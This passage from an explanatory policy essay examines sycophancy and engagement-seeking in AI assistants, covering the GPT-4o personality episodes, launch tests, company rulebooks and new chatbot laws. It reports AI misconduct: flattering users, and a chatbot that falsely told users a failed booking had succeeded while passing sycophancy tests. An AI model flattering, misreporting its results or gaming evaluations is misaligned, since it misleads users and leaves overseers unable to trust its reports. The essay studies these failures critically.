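*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed what these users wrote. Some credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. Others had given it a name and believed that no other model could be the same individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Phang and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in their November 2024 survey, where heavy users were slightly more distressed than others by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality.

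The new models may not have been less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across several generations of GPT models and found that empathy had not changed. People may have been reacting to a change in style, or to GPT-5's greater readiness to disagree with them.

The protests can't show how common such attachment is, because the people most upset had the most reason to post. They also don't show that the attachment was harmful. Someone who found GPT-4o comforting during a bad year could reasonably miss it, as they might miss a good doctor who retired.

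In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting customers choose personalities such as "friendly", "candid" or "quirky". This gives people more say over the product, but they may choose a manner that they will tire of within a month, as many did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

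## What could keep assistants from repeating the history of feeds?

Most of the remedies so far are developers' promises or laws that protect children. The promises directly address how companies train and choose their models, but outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep them. The laws are enforceable, but the strongest don't take effect until 2027 and mostly don't cover adults. There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies works in a commercial assistant, so the case for each depends mainly on how well it targets the failures already seen.

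### Tests that can block a launch

When OpenAI launched HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the staff who thought it felt off had no test results to support their view. OpenAI promised afterward to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to count staff's impressions as evidence. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish each update's known limitations.

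A company can get past an imperfect test by trying often enough. Suppose a sycophancy test wrongly passes one flattering version of an assistant in ten. If a team submits ten flattering versions, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the company then launches whichever approved version brings the most people back, it may well pick a flattering one. A test that can block a launch therefore works much better when the company's final choice doesn't depend only on return visits.

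Tests can also miss harmful conversations. The chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users gave harmful encouragement to the gullible 2% but did no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. To catch such behavior, testers would need long conversations with users who seem dependent, including some whose history the model remembers. They would also need cases where the user is right, because a model penalized for agreeing may learn to contradict people for no good reason.

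Outsiders have little evidence of how OpenAI's new process works. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also had not disclosed what scores a model needs for release. A company can also change its own rules. Nine days before the HH rollout began, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the framework it uses to assess risks before release.

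### Better measures of success

A blocking test removes the worst candidates, but the company still needs a way to choose among the rest. It could count completed tasks or ask people later whether the assistant helped.

Completed tasks are a good measure when something outside the conversation can confirm the result. A company can check whether code runs or a restaurant has the reservation, but not whether advice about a marriage was good. The measure also has to record what happened rather than what the user believes. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Using their survey answers to "Did you get your ticket booked?" as the measure would have rewarded the chatbot for that false claim.

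Asking people a month later addresses the gap Kleinberg and colleagues described between what people do on impulse and what they want on reflection. The indirect evidence for asking later is fairly good. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their lead in engagement within a month.

Later surveys are slow, though, and the people an assistant has served badly may not answer. Suppose it helped 70% of its users and harmed 30%. If 20% of those it helped answer the survey but only 5% of those it harmed do, about 90% of the replies will be favorable. People may also still rate flattery highly in a later survey if they never learn that the praise was wrong.

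### Limits on ratings as rewards

A company could cap the weight it gives to users' approval in training. In the invented business plan example, the flattering answer scores higher once approval gets more than about 43% of the weight, so a cap of 40% would be enough. The threshold differs for other questions, so a company would have to find a safe level by experiment.

Anthropic partly replaces human ratings with written principles. During training, its model uses a document called a constitution to critique and revise its own answers, "rather than relying solely on human feedback" (Fortune, 2026). An answer can then score well for following the principles even if a user would have disliked it. But the model may misjudge its own answers, and it is likely to miss the kinds of flattery it is prone to.

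A cap on rewards would do little if the company still used the number of people who come back to choose between saved versions of the model or between system prompts, so any limit would have to cover those choices too.

A company could still use ratings to find conversations worth investigating. People who can check the answers would then decide what the model should learn from those conversations.

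### What the companies' rulebooks ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, states that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Under newer versions, it should also support people's relationships outside the chat and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should not foster "excessive engagement or reliance" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, a standard close to that of Kleinberg and colleagues. Someone who just wants working code can rely on Claude to write it, but someone trying to learn programming may be better off with a hint.

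OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules gives people something concrete to examine and question. When HH came out, for example, the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so critics could hold OpenAI to its own standard. But the rule didn't prevent the launch, which came only two months after OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well the company's models followed the rules.

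More recent evidence on whether assistants follow the companies' rules is mixed. In a quarter of Naveed and Fain's cases, the default GPT-5.4-mini told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's 9% figure for sycophancy in Claude's personal guidance relied on grading by its own model. Neither result measures whether an assistant tries to get people to return, and on that point the companies' rules are still mostly statements of intent.

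### Ads, breaks and personality settings

Keeping ads out of answers prevents the kind of hidden selling that worked so well in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Outsiders can test this promise fairly easily compared with the others. They could repeatedly ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. But an assistant can serve advertisers without naming a product, for example by turning a conversation about stress toward weekend trips, so the test would also need questions unrelated to shopping.

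Break reminders are meant to interrupt absorbed users. California requires companies to show one every three hours to users they know are minors, and OpenAI added its own for long sessions in 2025. A three-hour interval is too long to affect most people. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and someone who chatted for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see a three-hour reminder. Users can also dismiss a reminder as easily as participants ignored the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

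Letting users choose the assistant's personality avoids imposing one manner on a billion people, but those who most want flattery may choose it. A setting for candor might be more useful than one for warmth. It could well work, since Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions made GPT-5.4-mini give in less often. People trusted that version less, but they hadn't asked for it, and someone who chose candor might mind it less. The default would still matter most, since people often leave settings alone.

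### Chatbot laws

These are the main laws that apply to chatbots' manipulation of users or their encouragement of dependence, as of December 2026:

| Law | Takes effect | Whom it protects | Main rules | Does it reach general assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Everyone | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Yes |
| New York's 2025 companion law | November 2025 | Everyone | Suicide protocol, notices that the user isn't talking to a human | Uncertain |
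| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Suicide protocol, notice that the chatbot is AI, break reminders for minors | Uncertain |
| California's Adam's Law | January 2027, with most duties from July | Under-18s | Time limits, memory off by default, limits on flattery and ads, audits | Probably some |
| New York's 2026 law | January 2027 | Under-18s, with age checks for adults | Twelve banned features | Yes |

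Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the California teenager who died in 2025. Like SB 243, it covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* found that SB 243 left companies unsure whether it covered general-purpose systems. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) concludes that the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for, so it probably covers some general assistants.

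Many of the new rules address tactics that researchers have documented. The text of Adam's Law published by CalMatters (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or claiming to have emotions. This requirement would cover several of the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found chatbots making when users said goodbye. The default settings limit a child to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day and turn off push notifications, and only a parent can change them. But the daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's.

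As written, the law also appears to remove SB 243's special rules for minors in January, six months before their replacements take effect.

#### Praise and agreement

California's legislators narrowed what the bill covered before it became law. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyzed a June draft that defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. The draft would have required measures against sycophancy likely to impair a user's autonomy. The final law instead requires measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

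The final wording is easier to apply because a reader can recognize gushing praise in a transcript, whereas an effect on engagement shows up only in the company's data. But it may not cover the more persuasive kind of sycophancy. For example, a chatbot might hear only a 15-year-old's side of a fight with a friend and calmly agree that the friend was selfish, without praising anyone. In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement seemed more authentic without compliments, so a company could comply by removing the compliments that make users suspicious and leaving the agreement.

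New York went further. The State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" without defining either word, and prohibits putting engagement ahead of a chatbot's safety guardrails. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who thinks such broad wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company might make its assistant curt with teenagers to avoid penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

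#### Memory and age checks

Both states restrict memory. California turns it off by default for children, though parents can turn it on. New York bans a chatbot from using a minor's health information or other personal matters learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session, and the bill makes no exception for parental consent. These limits make it harder for an assistant to learn what a particular child responds to. They may do less to prevent attachment, since memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults. The downside is that a teenager with diabetes would have to mention it every time they asked for a recipe.

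New York's law clearly covers general assistants. It applies to any generative AI system that people interact with in natural language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts tools for research or technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't qualify for the exemption.

New York's chatbot law also affects adults, because a company can offer the features banned for minors only to users it has established are adults. Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, objects that adults may therefore face age checks. The simplest way to comply would be to remove these features, which include flattery, for everyone who hasn't proved they are over 18. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer at least one way to prove age without government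 identification and must delete the age data afterward.

Under California's law, companies can either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. For apps, they will mostly rely on the age that the phone's operating system collected at setup, which a child could get around by using a parent's phone. A company can also avoid most of the law by excluding minors. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. The company still has to check ages and publish how it does so.

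These state laws could also be changed or overturned. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and companies could challenge the laws in court, especially those that restrict what a chatbot may write.

### European law, the FTC and the state lawsuits

The EU AI Act gives adults more protection on paper. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. But these bans require significant harm, which weakens them against tactics that affect each person only slightly. The hint of "one more thing" that De Freitas and colleagues tested took little more than a minute of each person's time, though a company using it on millions of users would gain a lot. The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design in online services.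 It isn't law yet, and how far it covers assistants will depend on its final wording.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company, Meta and xAI, to explain how their chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry is about companion chatbots, but several of the companies also make general assistants. It is useful because it lets the commission demand internal information, such as which measures Google and xAI use to choose among versions of their models, though it is not an accusation and imposes no rules.

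Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. Levy reports that the eight accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

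Consumer protection law is broad enough to cover a general assistant used by adults, so these cases could matter more than the companion laws. They could also reveal internal documents, as lawsuits and leaks did for Facebook. But they come after the alleged harm. The first jury verdict against feeds in Los Angeles came nearly 20 years after Facebook launched its News Feed. A company might also respond mainly by adding warnings.

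### A duty of loyalty

Most of these rules concern what a chatbot writes in a single reply. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that they miss much of the problem, because an assistant can reinforce a false belief by being consistently agreeable, even if it never writes anything false.

A duty of loyalty would apply to the choices a company makes about its assistant. Doctors and lawyers owe such a duty because patients and clients depend on them and can't easily check their work. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's personal information. For assistants, the duty could forbid a company from releasing one version over another because that version makes people more dependent, even if every sentence both versions produce is true.

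Two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, objected to Balkin's idea on the grounds that managers also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. The duty would also be hard to enforce. A company can always argue that people came back to a version because it was useful, so a regulator would need records of what the company knew when it chose that version, such as staff warnings about HH.

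Loyalty must also mean serving people's interests rather than their wishes, because a sycophantic assistant already serves their wishes. Georgetown Law warns that sycophantic AI agents could even break the law on a user's behalf.

### Portable memory

If people could move an assistant's memories to a competitor, those who disliked its ads or manner would find it easier to leave. EU law already gives people a right to receive the data they have given a company in a form that other software can read. But a company could export a user's chats and withhold the conclusions it drew from them, or supply a file that no competitor can use well. Portable memory is also a privacy risk, since one stolen file could contain a person's diagnoses, debts and quarrels.

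Making it easier to switch assistants might not reduce sycophancy. In a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, more than half of the people who tried three chatbots most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Competition would push companies to remove things that users notice and dislike, such as intrusive ads, but it could also push them to make their assistants more agreeable.

### Audits and private conversations

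Adam's Law requires a company whose chatbot is open to children to have an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years after that. Auditors must have access to the documents they need, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The company sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The June draft would have required annual audits, sent the full reports to the Attorney General, and had the Attorney General set up a way for researchers to use anonymized audit data. Under the final law, the Attorney General can obtain a full report only "for cause".

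An audit of this kind checks whether a company has the required policies and follows them. It might confirm that the company tests for flattery without checking whether the test works. Audits also cost money. Business groups told the committee that the bill would be burdensome, especially for startups, which may help explain why OpenAI could afford to support it.

Outside researchers could study how assistants affect users, but chats are much harder to study than feeds. Millions of people can see the same public post, and researchers can collect it without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues even reordered people's feeds with a browser extension. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, and normally only the user and the company see it.

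Researchers have three main ways around this, each with drawbacks. Users can donate their chats, but people who volunteer are unusual, and their chats contain other people's secrets. Researchers can pose as users, as De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o do, but a new account lacks months of memory and may not resemble a vulnerable person's. The company can also analyze its own records, but then it decides what to count and what to publish.

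Rare harms are the hardest for outside researchers to study. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, researchers would need a random sample of about 143,000 users to find about 100 such cases, and only OpenAI has that many conversations.

As a compromise, a company could let approved researchers analyze data on its own computers and take away only totals. The company would bear some of the cost, and the researchers could choose questions it would rather not ask. This needs strict safeguards, because careless access for research could cause the same kind of scandal that did feeds so much damage. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through an academic's personality quiz.

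### Objections to stricter rules

Some people object that adults should be free to talk to whatever kind of chatbot they like. Someone comforted by a warm, agreeable assistant during an illness may know exactly what it is. This is a good argument against banning warm assistants for adults, and it explains why legislators have concentrated on children. It is a much weaker defense of hidden steering, or of sycophancy that users mistake for impartial advice, because people can't choose something they don't know about. Disclosure, a candid default and an easy way to change that default would respect adults' choices more than a ban would.

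Rules can also make assistants less useful. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have kept minors from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior. He worried that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's law poses a similar but smaller risk. It prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a boy asked for help with an essay and mentioned that he hadn't slept for three days, a cautious company might have its assistant discuss only the essay.

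### Are assistants too different from feeds?

Forlini reports that OpenAI told California's legislators that its product differs from social media because it has no continuous scroll and most teenagers use it to work on specific projects. The first point is correct, so a ban on infinite scroll would hardly change ChatGPT. Newsom signed a law on social media the same day he signed Adam's Law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, explains that platforms must either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to under-16s or keep under-16s out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the law "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" and argued that its broad definition amounts to a ban on social media for that age group.

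Other remedies for feeds don't carry over to assistants either. A platform can offer a chronological feed, but an assistant has no neutral setting to return to, because every answer depends on how its maker trained it. The nearest equivalent is a chat without memory, which can still be sycophantic.

The second point is weaker because the fact that most people use assistants for projects doesn't protect the minority who use them in other ways, and even someone working on an essay can get undeserved praise. Assistants resemble feeds most in how companies decide what to release. Facebook kept a ranking formula because it helped the business, even though its own staff had warned about it, and OpenAI released HH partly because users came back more. Rules about how companies measure success and make launch decisions address this weakness in both products.

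Some of the differences also make assistants harder to correct than feeds. Users caught HH within days because it flattered nearly everyone and they could post its absurd replies on social media. If an assistant flattered only the few users who reward flattery, they would have little reason to complain, and other users wouldn't receive such replies.
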